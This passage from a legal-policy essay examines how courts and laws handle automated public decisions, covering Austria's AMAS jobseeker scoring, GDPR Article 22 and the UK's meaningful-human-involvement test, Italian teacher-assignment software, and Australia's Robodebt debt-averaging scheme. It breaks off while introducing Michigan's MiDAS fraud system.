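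The court also held that the service does not exercise public authority when it counsels jobseekers, although it does when it decides on unemployment benefit. People can use counselling without drawing benefit, so the court did not regard it as preparation for a benefit decision, even where the jobseeker is already on benefit. Nobody has a legal claim to a particular support plan or to the measures in it. If the jobseeker and the counsellor cannot agree on a plan, the local office sets it alone.

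The usual safeguards of administrative procedure, such as a hearing, written reasons and an appeal, apply to acts of public authority. If Dekker loses a training place because she is in the low group, she has no final act of that kind to challenge. Data protection law is probably the main legal control on her score.

Under that law, the court found the first annulment mistaken. Article 22 could still apply even though the counsellors made the final decision, because the lender in the SCHUFA case did too. A separation between the calculation and the final decision that may be purely formal could not take the calculation outside Article 22. In making this comparison, the court did not discuss whether it mattered that the counsellors and the program belonged to the same organisation.

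The higher court accepted that instructions and training might show that counsellors did not rely exclusively on AMAS, but AMAS could still largely determine a jobseeker's group. The lower court would have to establish which other factors counted, how much they counted, and how counsellors were to use the score. It had made no findings on this, so the case went back for an oral hearing. The employment service statute contained no rule authorising automated decisions, so if AMAS was decisive, the service would need another legal basis with suitable safeguards. The lower court had not examined whether one existed.

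### What persuaded the court in 2025

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban a second time. It now applied the SCHUFA test and concluded that the counsellors' role was substantive. PPC Land reports the facts on which it relied:

- Counsellors always held a personal interview before they assessed someone's chances.
- Their training covered how to assess a person independently and which factors the model missed.
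- They could correct the score, and had to if their own assessment differed. The program could not overwrite a correction.
- They received a computer-generated explanation of each classification, and a designated colleague in each regional office could check a result that seemed implausible.
- The service tracked corrections so that it could step in if counsellors routinely accepted the scores.
- Counsellors had to explain their view to jobseekers and document disagreements, and ombuds staff handled complaints.

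Some of these arrangements are much better than a final signature. In the second version of Dekker's housing office, the case officer had no field for correcting her household income, whereas an Austrian counsellor had a field for corrections and an explanation that made it easier to see where the score might be wrong.

The list mostly describes what the service instructed and enabled counsellors to do. The court found "no indications" that, in practice, they would treat AMAS as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, and researchers have since measured this tendency in experiments with officials. The court considered the service's precautions sufficient.

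PPC Land's account of the 30-page ruling contains no figure for how often counsellors had changed a score. The service had tested AMAS from the end of 2018, but counsellors did not yet have to use it. The service deleted the data, presumably including any record of corrections, almost five years before the judgment. So the court seems to have had little evidence of whether counsellors tended to accept the scores or change them.

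The court's assessment had to be partly a forecast, because the authority had banned the system before its full launch and the Supreme Administrative Court had asked partly about its intended use. But a lack of warning signs is weak evidence when a system has never been in regular operation. Monitoring corrections could have produced better evidence within months if someone outside the service had been able to see the results.

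The order of the steps also matters. *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a presentation by the German e-government network NEGZ, describes the Austrian system as a "second opinion". A second opinion normally follows a first, but the Austrian guideline made the score the starting point. If counsellors had written down their own estimate before seeing the score, the service could have counted how often they changed their minds afterwards, and counsellors would have found it harder to adopt the score without thinking about the person.

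The EU agency Eurofound writes in *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) that the ruling supports continued use of AMAS, and that the data protection authority could still lodge an extraordinary appeal. But Kopf told reporters that the service would not revive AMAS, because too much time had passed and it would now probably use AI instead of regression.

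### Better oversight, fewer rights

The service won by showing that its counsellors had real influence. Article 22 therefore did not apply, and jobseekers could not use its protections, including the rights to have a person intervene, to put their own view and to contest the decision. In practice, the AMAS interview offered much of this. Jobseekers lost more on the right to an explanation, which the Court of Justice had strengthened a few months earlier in another Austrian case.

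A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be intelligible, so a mathematical formula or a detailed description of every computing step is not enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that wants to keep details secret must disclose them to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

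An explanation of this kind could help Dekker. She might learn that she would have been in the medium group without her care responsibilities, and point out that she no longer has any. After the 2025 ruling, she would have no clear right to such an explanation. The GDPR requires information about the logic "at least" where Article 22 applies, which leaves some room to argue that it is also required in other cases. She could still ask for her data and have errors corrected. Her counsellor would also have to discuss the score with her, but only because the service's own guideline required it, and the service can change a guideline more easily than Parliament can change a statute.

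This matters little if the counsellor reassesses every case from scratch, because the counsellor then provides the protection. It matters more when the score strongly influences the decision without determining it. If counsellors correct one score in four, a court might find that their role is substantive. The jobseekers in the other three cases would then have no clear right to find out why the program scored them as it did, because Article 22 has no intermediate level of protection.

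The rule also gives authorities a good reason to involve people in decisions, since an automated decision needs specific legislation. But once the human role is just large enough that a decision no longer counts as automated, the authority gains no legal benefit from improving that role further, and it no longer has to explain its model to the people it scores.

### The British test

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since written the human role into statute, replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under these articles, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever applies this test must consider, among other things, the extent to which profiling produced the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or do not qualify.

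A British court looking at AMAS would examine what the counsellor contributed, whereas a court applying the SCHUFA test would examine how strongly the outcome depends on the score. The two tests will often give the same result, but they could differ for a conscientious counsellor who talks to each jobseeker for half an hour and then agrees with the score 98 times out of 100. That counsellor's involvement looks meaningful, yet the score almost perfectly predicts the outcome. The obligation to consider profiling brings the British test somewhat closer to the European one, because it directs attention to the score's weight.

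The British wording suits a single authority well, since it doesn't matter whether the program and the official belong to different bodies. It works less well for credit agencies. If a bank follows a score without meaningful human involvement, the bank has taken the automated decision and must explain it to the customer, but the agency has the formula, so the gap that worried the Court of Justice could reopen. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it.

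British law also treats fully automated decisions differently. It now generally permits significant ones if the organisation informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An authority that admits to full automation must provide these safeguards but can usually keep its system, so it has less reason to exaggerate the human role. Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies even partly on health or other sensitive data. AMAS used data on health impairments, so a British counterpart would still depend heavily on proof of meaningful human involvement.

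### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed its own changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital legislation. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions for allowing them. It would also have made clear that a company can automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. The contract rule would make little difference to an employment service, which would need legislation anyway.

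The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, found in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that these changes appeared to be gone from the first compromise draft of February 2026. The Council announced its agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists the position's main changes to the GDPR, including rules on sensitive data and AI training, and mentions none to Article 22. This suggests that the member states still want to leave the article unchanged, though a news summary may have left out a small amendment.

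The European Parliament had not settled its position at that point, and negotiations between the institutions cannot start until it does. The Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) expected in its *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) that the Council and Parliament would need at least two to three years to agree. Until they do, Article 22 applies in its original wording, and authorities that score people have to apply the SCHUFA test.

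## Italy's teacher assignments: discretion exercised in the code

The Austrian courts asked how much a counsellor could still change after a program had produced a score. In Italy, nobody had that role when the education ministry assigned teachers to schools in 2015 and 2016. Software matched the teachers to posts, and the ministry announced the results. People had made the important choices earlier, when they set the program's rules, and the Italian courts had to decide which safeguards belong at that stage.

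### Two rounds of assignments

Law 107 of 2015 authorised the ministry to hire teachers permanently from its ranked waiting lists. Teachers applied once and listed all of Italy's provinces in order of preference. In phase B the ministry filled regular posts that were still vacant after normal hiring, and in phase C it added posts for extra teaching and short-term cover. The law required the ministry to match teachers to posts by going down each teacher's list of provinces in order and, within each province, following the teacher's preference between ordinary and special-needs posts.

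A group of upper-secondary teachers received their offers in phase B, in September 2015. According to the judgment that settled their case, *Cons. Stato Sez. VI, n. 2270* (2019), they had asked for upper-secondary schools, but the program gave them lower-secondary posts in distant provinces, in subjects they had never taught. Within weeks, phase C gave lower-ranked teachers the subject and home province they had asked for.

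The second dispute concerned a national round of transfers in 2016. Teachers hired in phase C complained that the program had sent them far from home even though there were vacancies in the provinces they had listed first.

The phases themselves could have produced such results, if a teacher placed in phase B could no longer compete for the posts that opened in phase C. The ministry may also have given its contractor a wrong instruction, the contractor may have made a programming mistake, or the data may have been wrong. The teachers could not tell which, because they received no reasons and no official had examined their individual cases. In the transfer dispute, the ministry argued that the algorithm simply put the ministry's directives into mathematical form, but it did not show the judges that this was true.

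The first group of teachers got better posts before their case was decided. In August 2017 the Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), Italy's highest administrative court, ordered the ministry to look again, without relying on the computer's results, for local posts that suited the teachers' profiles and ranking. By the 2018/19 school year they were working in upper-secondary schools. The court later treated this correction as indirect confirmation that the program had gone wrong, but the confirmation is fairly weak because some of those posts may have become vacant in the meantime.

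### Software as an administrative act

The teachers' union Gilda asked the ministry for the algorithm behind the 2016 transfers. The ministry provided a memorandum from its contractor, HPE Services, describing how the program prepared the data, assigned districts and schools, and released the results. The ministry refused to disclose the source code, arguing that code is not an administrative document and that intellectual property law protects it.

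TAR Lazio (2017), the regional administrative court in Rome, ordered disclosure. It found that the program alone had determined each teacher's post, so the algorithm had in effect become the procedure, merging the preparatory acts and the final act. The court classified the software as a computerised administrative act, at least for the purpose of access to documents.

The court considered several objections. One was that officials cannot read code. The court answered that the ministry had chosen to use it and that a citizen can hire an expert. Another was that a private company had written the code, but the Italian rules on access also cover private documents that an authority uses for a public task. The most serious objection was that software only carries out a decision the authority has already made. The court replied that the ministry had merely outlined the conditions for a decision,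 and that the software gave it specific content. In other words, whoever turns even a detailed rule into steps a computer can follow has to make it more specific.

The same chamber of the court later took a much harsher view. In a 2018 judgment, which it repeated in May 2019, it annulled transfers because it found that no real administrative activity had taken place. The second judgment appears in La Nuova Procedura Civile's *No all'utilizzo di algoritmi nei procedimenti amministrativi* (2019). The court held that an authority could not hand over a procedure, however complicated, to an impersonal mechanism that could not assess individual cases. It also held that an algorithm could never secure the participation, transparency and reasons guaranteed by the Italian procedure act, Law 241 of 1990.

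This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 ruling, which treated the software as the procedure itself. But the harsher judgments identify a real problem. If a single run of a program both prepares and makes the decision, a teacher has no chance to learn what the ministry intends and respond before it decides.

### Three requirements from the Council of State

The Council of State welcomed computers in the mid-1990s because machines do not lose concentration during repetitive work, as Previti (2021) recalls in *Regulation issues of algorithmic administrative decisions*. It again supported automation in April 2019, in the case about the hiring plan, holding that authorities should generally be encouraged to use software that leads directly to a decision when they have many applications, objective data and no discretion.

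It attached conditions, however. A rule inside an algorithm is still a general administrative rule, which people make and the machine only applies. The rule must be reasonable and proportionate, and give a definite answer for every possible case, however unlikely. Software cannot exercise discretion, so people must exercise any discretion while developing the program. A court must be able to review how they built the program, which data they entered, whether the data were valid, and whether the rule makes sense.

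The same chamber went further in December, in the transfer dispute. In *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), it saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to bound decisions. It also described the algorithm as a procedural and investigative tool, although in April it had called the algorithm an administrative act. The difference could matter to people who want to go to court early, because they can usually challenge a tool only through the decision it leads to. The court also derived three principles from the GDPR. It followed them in judgment 881 of February 2020, and Italy's 2023 procurement code adopted them for public contracts.

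The first is that the algorithm must be knowable. People have a right to know that an algorithm is involved and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The authority must be able to disclose who wrote it, how they developed it, what priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. It must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can understand it. A supplier of software for official decisions cannot rely on business secrecy. A useful explanation for a teacher would list, in order, the posts the program checked for her and give the reason each went to somebody else.

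Under the second principle, the algorithm must not be the sole decider, and somebody must be able to check its result and confirm or reject it. This is difficult in a national matching exercise, because an official who moves one teacher to Bari has to move whoever already has the post there. Correcting results one at a time could therefore create new mistakes. A more practical check would be to hold back the results, look for cases where a lower-ranked teacher received a post that a higher-ranked one preferred to their own, and run the program again after fixing the cause. The December ruling does not explain how this principle fits with the praise in April for mass sorting without human intervention.

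Third, the algorithm must not discriminate, even if it is knowable and somebody checks it. Authorities have to correct inaccurate data and reduce the risk of biased results. The transfer case also included a complaint about unequal treatment, though it had little to do with code. Special-needs teachers had to stay in that type of post for five years before they could apply to transfer to ordinary posts, while Law 107 itself waived a comparable three-year restriction for other teachers. The court found this difference unjustified. A test of the program would probably have missed the problem, because it would have covered only the people whom the rules allowed to apply.

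Both groups of teachers won. In December, the court held that the impossibility of understanding how the program had assigned the posts was enough to invalidate the procedure. It had said much the same in April, when it also had evidence of specific breaches of Law 107.

But the December ruling also reduced one of the traditional protections. The court held that not every rule of the procedure act had to apply to algorithms, and said that the duty to notify people that a procedure has started need not apply mechanically. It regarded transparency, in the form of a justification for the result, as the essential safeguard. An explanation helps a teacher to contest an assignment after she has received it. If the program has the wrong number of years of service for her, it would be much better to show her the data before the run, though that would not help if the rule itself was wrong.

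Italian courts have since protected applicants from software at the intake stage. Primerano cites a 2022 ruling by the administrative court in Milan about a candidate who had left a field blank in an online form. The system accepted the form and sent a confirmation with an identification code, but the authority then excluded the candidate. The court annulled the exclusion.

### Who chose the weight?

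Suppose two teachers, Conti and Ferri, want the same post in Bari. The ministry scores each from 0 to 10 on length of service, family ties in the province, and qualifications. It multiplies the service score by 5 and the qualifications score by 2, and is deciding whether to multiply the family ties score by 3 or 4.

| | Service | Family ties | Qualifications | Total with family weight 3 | Total with family weight 4 |
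|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conti | 9 | 3 | 7 | 68 | 71 |
| Ferri | 5 | 9 | 6 | 64 | 73 |

Changing the weight from 3 to 4 moves the post from Conti to Ferri, though nothing about either teacher has changed. Once the ministry has fixed the weight, the assignment is a bound decision, and any official who recalculates it will get the same answer. The discretion lay in choosing the weight, and whoever chose it also decided between many other pairs of teachers without knowing who they were.

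Primerano calls this anticipatory discretion and argues that the safeguards must move to the same early stage, when people choose the criteria and the data. On this view, an algorithm works like a general administrative act, such as a circular or a plan. The comparison is convincing, but the Italian procedure act exempts general acts from its rules on participation and from the duty to give reasons. If courts simply treat the weights as a general act, the choice moves to a stage where Conti has no right to be heard and the ministry does not have to explain itself.

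Primerano also holds that such rules leave officials some discretion in individual cases, because they require consistency without imposing a strict command. This fits an official applying guidelines, but in the teacher assignments no official was there to use any discretion that remained.

A national collective agreement set out the rules for the 2016 transfers, the ministry put them into an order, and HPE wrote the program. According to Unid Professional's *Procedura mobilità docenti*, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, later accepted that the parties to such an agreement could give priority to something other than points. Negotiation lets unions speak for teachers before anyone knows who will lose. But unions would be unlikely to negotiate over how the program breaks ties or which applications it processes first, and those details can also decide who gets a post.

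An individual teacher can object only after the assignments are made. Disputes about the transfers themselves go to the ordinary courts, and La Nuova Procedura Civile (2023) reports a case about the 2016–17 round that a teacher won. She proved that she had taken part, how many points she had and which post she had received, and the ministry did not contest these facts.

Article 12 of the procedure act, which requires authorities to publish their criteria before they award grants, is a partial model for earlier scrutiny. The ministry could publish its weights in the same way, run the program on the previous year's applications with a weight of 3 and a weight of 4, and report how many teachers would have changed places. Conti still wouldn't know that the choice would affect her, but her union could see who was likely to gain or lose and comment before the ministry decided.

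### German, Spanish, English and Italian limits

Section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act bars the full automation of discretionary decisions and requires legislation to authorise any full automation. Ferrari Zumbini adds that German authorities must separately consider relevant information a person provides if the program cannot process it. This would help a housing-allowance applicant like Rosa Dekker if she sent in a lease that the program could not read.

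Section 35a would protect Conti less. Once the weights are fixed, her assignment leaves nothing to assess, so German legislation could permit full automation. The provision applies to the individual decision, not to the earlier choice of a weight. One advantage over Italian law is that Parliament or a rule-maker must publicly authorise the automation. Italian lawyers disagree about whether authorities need such authorisation. Primerano thinks an authority's general power to organise its own work is enough, but cites a 2025 ruling of the Veneto administrative court in connection with the opposite view.

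Some Spanish scholars argue for a "reservation for humans", a legal rule that would keep certain decisions for people. In the version that Ferrari Zumbini describes, automating a measure may be arbitrary, and therefore unconstitutional, if without full human supervision nobody considers factors an official would have weighed. Other Spanish scholars would confine full automation to bound decisions. The argument is strongest for cases like Dekker's hardship claim, because nobody can list every form of hardship in advance. It is weaker where the alternative is an official with two minutes per file, who will not weigh those factors either. A reservation also does little to address the choice of weights, which people already make.

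English courts approach the problem through the rule against fettering discretion, which is much older than administrative software. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a company applied for an investment grant after spending more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The Board of Trade's policy was to refuse grants for items worth less than £25. The House of Lords accepted the policy because an authority with many applications may adopt a rule, provided it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

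On this approach, an English ministry with discretion over teacher transfers could use the weights 5, 3 and 2, but it would also need someone who could read a letter from Conti about a sick parent and depart from the ranking. A program that allowed no exceptions would probably fetter the discretion, as would an official who never made any. Under German law, an authority must establish whether a decision involves discretion before automating it, whereas the English rule lets the authority standardise its decisions but requires it to consider requests for exceptions. Neither approach gives Conti a say in choosing the weights.

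Italy's Law 132 of 2025 limits AI to a supporting role. Its Article 14 requires authorities to ensure that people can understand how an AI system works and trace its use. Ferrari Zumbini takes traceability to mean that the authority must document when it used the system, which data the system processed and what intermediate results the system produced. Such records might have shown where the teachers' assignments went wrong.

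The law might not have applied to them, though. It uses the EU AI Act's definition, under which an AI system infers from its input how to generate an output. A program that sorts teachers by fixed rules probably falls outside that definition, so the principles from 2019 would still govern it. Those principles are becoming stricter about the human role. According to Primerano, the Lazio court held in February 2026 that authorities cannot delegate their decisions completely to an automated system, particularly where the decision involves evaluation or discretion.

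### Human, automated and hybrid decisions

Ferrari Zumbini proposes replacing the traditional division between bound and discretionary decisions with three categories: human, automated and hybrid. The old division suits the teacher assignments poorly, because the courts called them bound even though the rules behind them contained choices that determined where people would live. It also suits poorly those statutes under which software makes evaluative judgements from facts that people have gathered, as in Australian aged care.

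The new categories would tell people whether anyone considered their case, which they badly need to know. They could also help legislators assign safeguards, for example by requiring human review on request for every automated decision. But "hybrid" would cover both an Austrian counsellor who interviews a jobseeker and corrects the score, and an official who approves hundreds of computer-generated refusals without opening the files. A court would still have to find out who could change the outcome, and when, to distinguish the two.

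The older division also covers what the law requires the authority to consider, which the new one does not. If Dekker's income is below the ceiling, she is entitled to the allowance and a court can often order the city to pay, but if she relies on hardship, the court will usually have to send the case back because the choice belongs to the city. This is true whether a person, a program or both produced the refusal. The three categories would therefore work better alongside the bound/discretionary division than in place of it. Neither division takes account of where the rules came from, since the teacher assignments would count as automated whether the family weight came from Parliament, a union agreement or a programmer.

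### What access to the code adds

The Lazio court saw some use in the ministry's memorandum, which, unlike the code, ordinary teachers could understand. But it was one party's description of its own program, and the court held that the union needed the source code to check for programming errors.

Gilda gave the code to a team of engineers. Molise Tabloid, a regional news site, reports the union's account of what they found. The programmers had written the first transfer phase in COBOL, an old programming language, and the other three in C. The engineers considered the result far too convoluted for a fairly simple task. Some lines of code and the description of the database were missing, and the engineers could not establish whether the ministry or the contractor had prepared and processed the input data. They concluded that it was impossible to check fully how the program had moved teachers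 around the country.

The union had commissioned this report, and clumsy code can still produce correct results. The omissions from the ministry's disclosure are the more important finding, because they do not depend on judgments about programming style. To explain one teacher's assignment, an expert needs the version of the program that ran, the data that went into it, and preferably a log of the steps it took. The ministry had disclosed only part of the program, and neither the data nor a log.

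Spain's Supreme Court ruled on a similar request on 11 September 2025, recognising the right of Civio, a non-profit, to the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. When a program applies fixed eligibility rules, an expert can compare its code with the regulation and discover, for instance, that it leaves out a group that ought to qualify.

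The two cases also differ in who asked for the code. Gilda received it to protect its members and could use it only for that purpose. The Lazio court distinguished this access from the public's general right to information, which Italian law restricts to protect intellectual property and trade secrets. Civio is a transparency organisation, and its success matters because people wrongly turned down by a program may never suspect an error, let alone pay for an expert.

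Ferrari Zumbini warns that disclosing too much technical material may make a system harder to examine, and favours focused explanations. This is a serious concern for learned models, because their code may not show much about why the model treats one person differently from another. In a program like the one for Conti and Ferri, an expert could quickly find the family weight. But to learn why it was 4 and not 3, Conti would need the minutes of the negotiations or the ministry's instructions to its contractor, and if a programmer picked the number, there may be no such document.

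## Robodebt: automated fact-finding and the right to be heard

The Italian education ministry did not ask teachers for their side before its program assigned them to schools. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services wrote to current and former welfare recipients to ask for theirs before it claimed money back. But by then a computer had compared the recipients' declared earnings with annual tax data and found a discrepancy, which the department left them to explain.

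### How a year's wages became a debt

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. Employers tell the tax office only how much they paid someone and over what period, and they may give the period as the whole financial year. Robodebt compared these totals with the earnings people had declared. If a difference remained unexplained, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the reported period and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

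Suppose Rosa Dekker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 and claims a benefit. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the whole year.

| Per fortnight | Actual income | Averaged income | Benefit paid | Benefit due on averaged income | Apparent overpayment |
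|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | none | not claimed | none |
| Last 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$500 | A$50 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850, and a 10 per cent penalty raises the bill to A$6,435. Dekker owes nothing, because she had no income while she was on the benefit.

If her employer had reported the correct dates, the system would have put all her earnings in the first half of the year and found no debt. Correct dates alone would not have ensured an accurate result for a casual worker with irregular shifts, because the total doesn't show how much the worker earned in each fortnight.

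Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, warned about the error in 2017. He thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. The departments had less excuse for surprise because, as Carney (2026) notes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, they already held data contradicting the assumption of stable earnings.

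### The recipient as investigator

Data matching predated Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, described the earlier practice in an overview that barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to provide more specific pay information. Officers sometimes used averages, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement.

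Robodebt removed most of this work. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it had previously reviewed in a year. Tax data now counted as the primary evidence of income, and the system could raise a debt even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed the data. The expected savings depended on involving officials as little as possible.

This shifted the burden of proof, which determines who loses when evidence is missing. Previously, if nobody knew what Dekker had earned in March, the department had to find out before it could claim a debt. Under Robodebt, she had to find out herself or pay the debt. In a case study of the scheme, Clarke writes that recipients had to "prosecute their innocence".

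They were badly placed to do so. The letters could concern earnings from five years before, although the department had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want a former employer to know they had been on welfare. Recipients, unlike the department, had no legal power to compel employers to provide records. The department wrote "You need to tell us" in the letters, although it had not issued them under any of its statutory powers to demand information. Its staff had also left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would respond online.

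The website also sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared, or counted the same wages twice because it failed to match an employer's name.

### Match, letter or silence

The department initially selected 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. A discrepancy found by the data match was not yet a debt, and people who could produce payslips had some chance of clearing it, even after the letter.

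The department wrote to former recipients at the addresses or online accounts it had on file, though some had moved or stopped checking years earlier. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could expect most people not to respond. For somebody who never received the letter, the data match was the decisive step, because the system would apply the average without any further information.

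Other people logged on and confirmed the employer's figure, as the letter instructed. Dekker might well have done the same, since she had earned A$26,000 that year. The website did not warn her that the system would spread the money over fortnights in which she had no job. Her confirmation would then have been the decisive step, even though the figure was correct.

Officials later defended averaging as a last resort for people who had not replied. A failure to reply explains why the department lacked payslips, but it is not evidence of what Dekker earned in March. Under the older procedure, an officer would then have asked her employer. It therefore seems wrong to say that people caused their debts by failing to reply. Their silence triggered the debt, but the system calculated the amount from tax data, using a rule that officials had chosen in advance. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced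 debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online version of the scheme.

### The cases and the Royal Commission

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. But the proposal that cabinet's spending committee approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary.

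The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while the departments were preparing that proposal. It also found that in 2017 Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commission classified both as serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people. It did not refer either case to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence.

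The Ombudsman's April 2017 report concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. A different finding might have ended the scheme, but ministers instead cited the report against their critics for the next two years. According to the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission, the department carried out about 220,000 reviews under the first online version and about 929,000 under the versions that followed from early 2017. Roughly four in five reviews therefore came after newspapers had begun reporting demonstrably wrong debts.

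Two women, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the issue to the Federal Court in 2019. In Masterton's case, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish a debt because her income had not been steady. The department recalculated her debt as zero and so avoided a ruling. In September the solicitor-general, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging could not establish a debt for anyone unless other evidence showed that their income had been steady over the dates the employer had reported. The government settled Amato's case in November and accepted a court declaration that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

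Robodebt differs from *Pintarich* because its unlawfulness did not depend on whether a human mind had reached a conclusion. Even a conscientious official could not lawfully have found a debt on this evidence, so a statute attributing a computer's output to an official would not have helped the department.

A class action led to refunds and a settlement in 2020. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and the debts it had to refund or cancel totalled A$1.751 billion. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. Carney puts the overall total at A$2.4 billion. *Accountability and justice* gives a pre-Royal Commission estimate that about 433,000 people had wrongful debts, while Carney, drawing on the commission's report, counts 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. According to Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*,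 the scheme cost government agencies A$971 million. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Its 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for government automation. That framework was still in development when the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) asked for public comments.

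### A hearing before the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must get a hearing before their payments end, because an eligible person may have nothing to live on while waiting for the outcome. New York City had given recipients seven days' notice and let them object in writing, but they got an oral hearing only after the payments had stopped. The court found written objections insufficient because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case. It required the city to give notice with detailed reasons and to let recipients speak in person and question adverse witnesses. An impartial official then had to base the decision on the evidence from the hearing and state reasons for it.

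*Goldberg* is not binding in Australia, and it concerned payments that people were living on. Robodebt mostly claimed back old payments, so a former recipient with a new job could often wait for a hearing without hardship. Others could not, because the department also deducted debts from their current benefits.

Robodebt's timing was better than the New York procedure's, because the department invited a response before it raised a debt. But the response could not serve as a hearing, because the department had no evidence of fortnightly income for anyone to dispute. Dekker would have received a correct annual total and had to guess why it mattered.

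*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American law professor Danielle Citron, deals with notices of this kind. Citron argues that automated systems often give an outcome without showing which facts and rules produced it, so the person cannot prepare for a hearing. At the hearing, an official may trust the computer too much to question it. In Colorado, programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. A claimant who knew only that her benefit had stopped could hardly discover that the program had applied a rule the legislature never passed. Citron therefore wanted systems to record the facts and rules behind each decision, and hearing officers to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer.

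Such a record would have helped Dekker a lot. If the letter had said "we have assumed that you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year", she could have spotted the error immediately. It would have helped her less if her work history had been irregular and she had no payslips, because she would have known what was wrong with the department's figure but still had to prove the right one.

### Can a later appeal cure the error?

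A government could reply that early mistakes matter little if people can appeal afterwards. The Australian version of this argument is stronger than most because a tribunal could reconsider a welfare debt from the beginning, on both the facts and the law, at no charge to the applicant. Holding a full hearing for each of 20,000 letters a week would also have been extremely expensive, and much of the money would have gone to cases that a few payslips could settle.

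The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which allowed the government to stop disability benefits before an oral hearing. The court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of further safeguards and the cost to the government. It thought disability recipients were less likely than welfare recipients to be destitute, and decisions about them rested mainly on medical reports. Robodebt does badly even on this more lenient test. The risk of error was very high, and the obvious safeguard, a request to the employer, costs much less than a hearing.

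Few wrongful debts reached the external tribunal, which also weakens the argument. Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 did, which would be roughly 400 of the 794,000. People first had to go through an internal review, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. The department may have corrected some of the other debts at internal review, before the refunds, but nobody knows how many, because it did not tag Robodebt cases and Royal Commission staff had to identify the tribunal cases by hand.

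Successful appeals had little effect on other people's cases. Several tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department followed their directions in those cases but kept averaging in others. It did not appeal the rulings, and few people knew about them because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The tribunal's successor can refer systemic problems to departments and ministers, but someone still has to bring a case that exposes them.

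An appeal can therefore correct an occasional mistake about one person, but it works poorly when a program repeats the same mistake in hundreds of thousands of cases and most of the people affected cannot see the mistake. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency give people ample opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before referring it for recovery, and that staff suspend recovery during a dispute unless the law expressly allowed them to continue. Suspending recovery would have protected people's money while they looked for payslips, but the agency would still need a rule requiring it to find its own evidence.

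### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake two years before Robodebt, and its accusation against claimants was more serious. Its MiDAS system, which began operating in 2013, checked claims against employers' records for discrepancies. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) alleged, as the federal appeals court described it, that the system spread quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have hidden wages.

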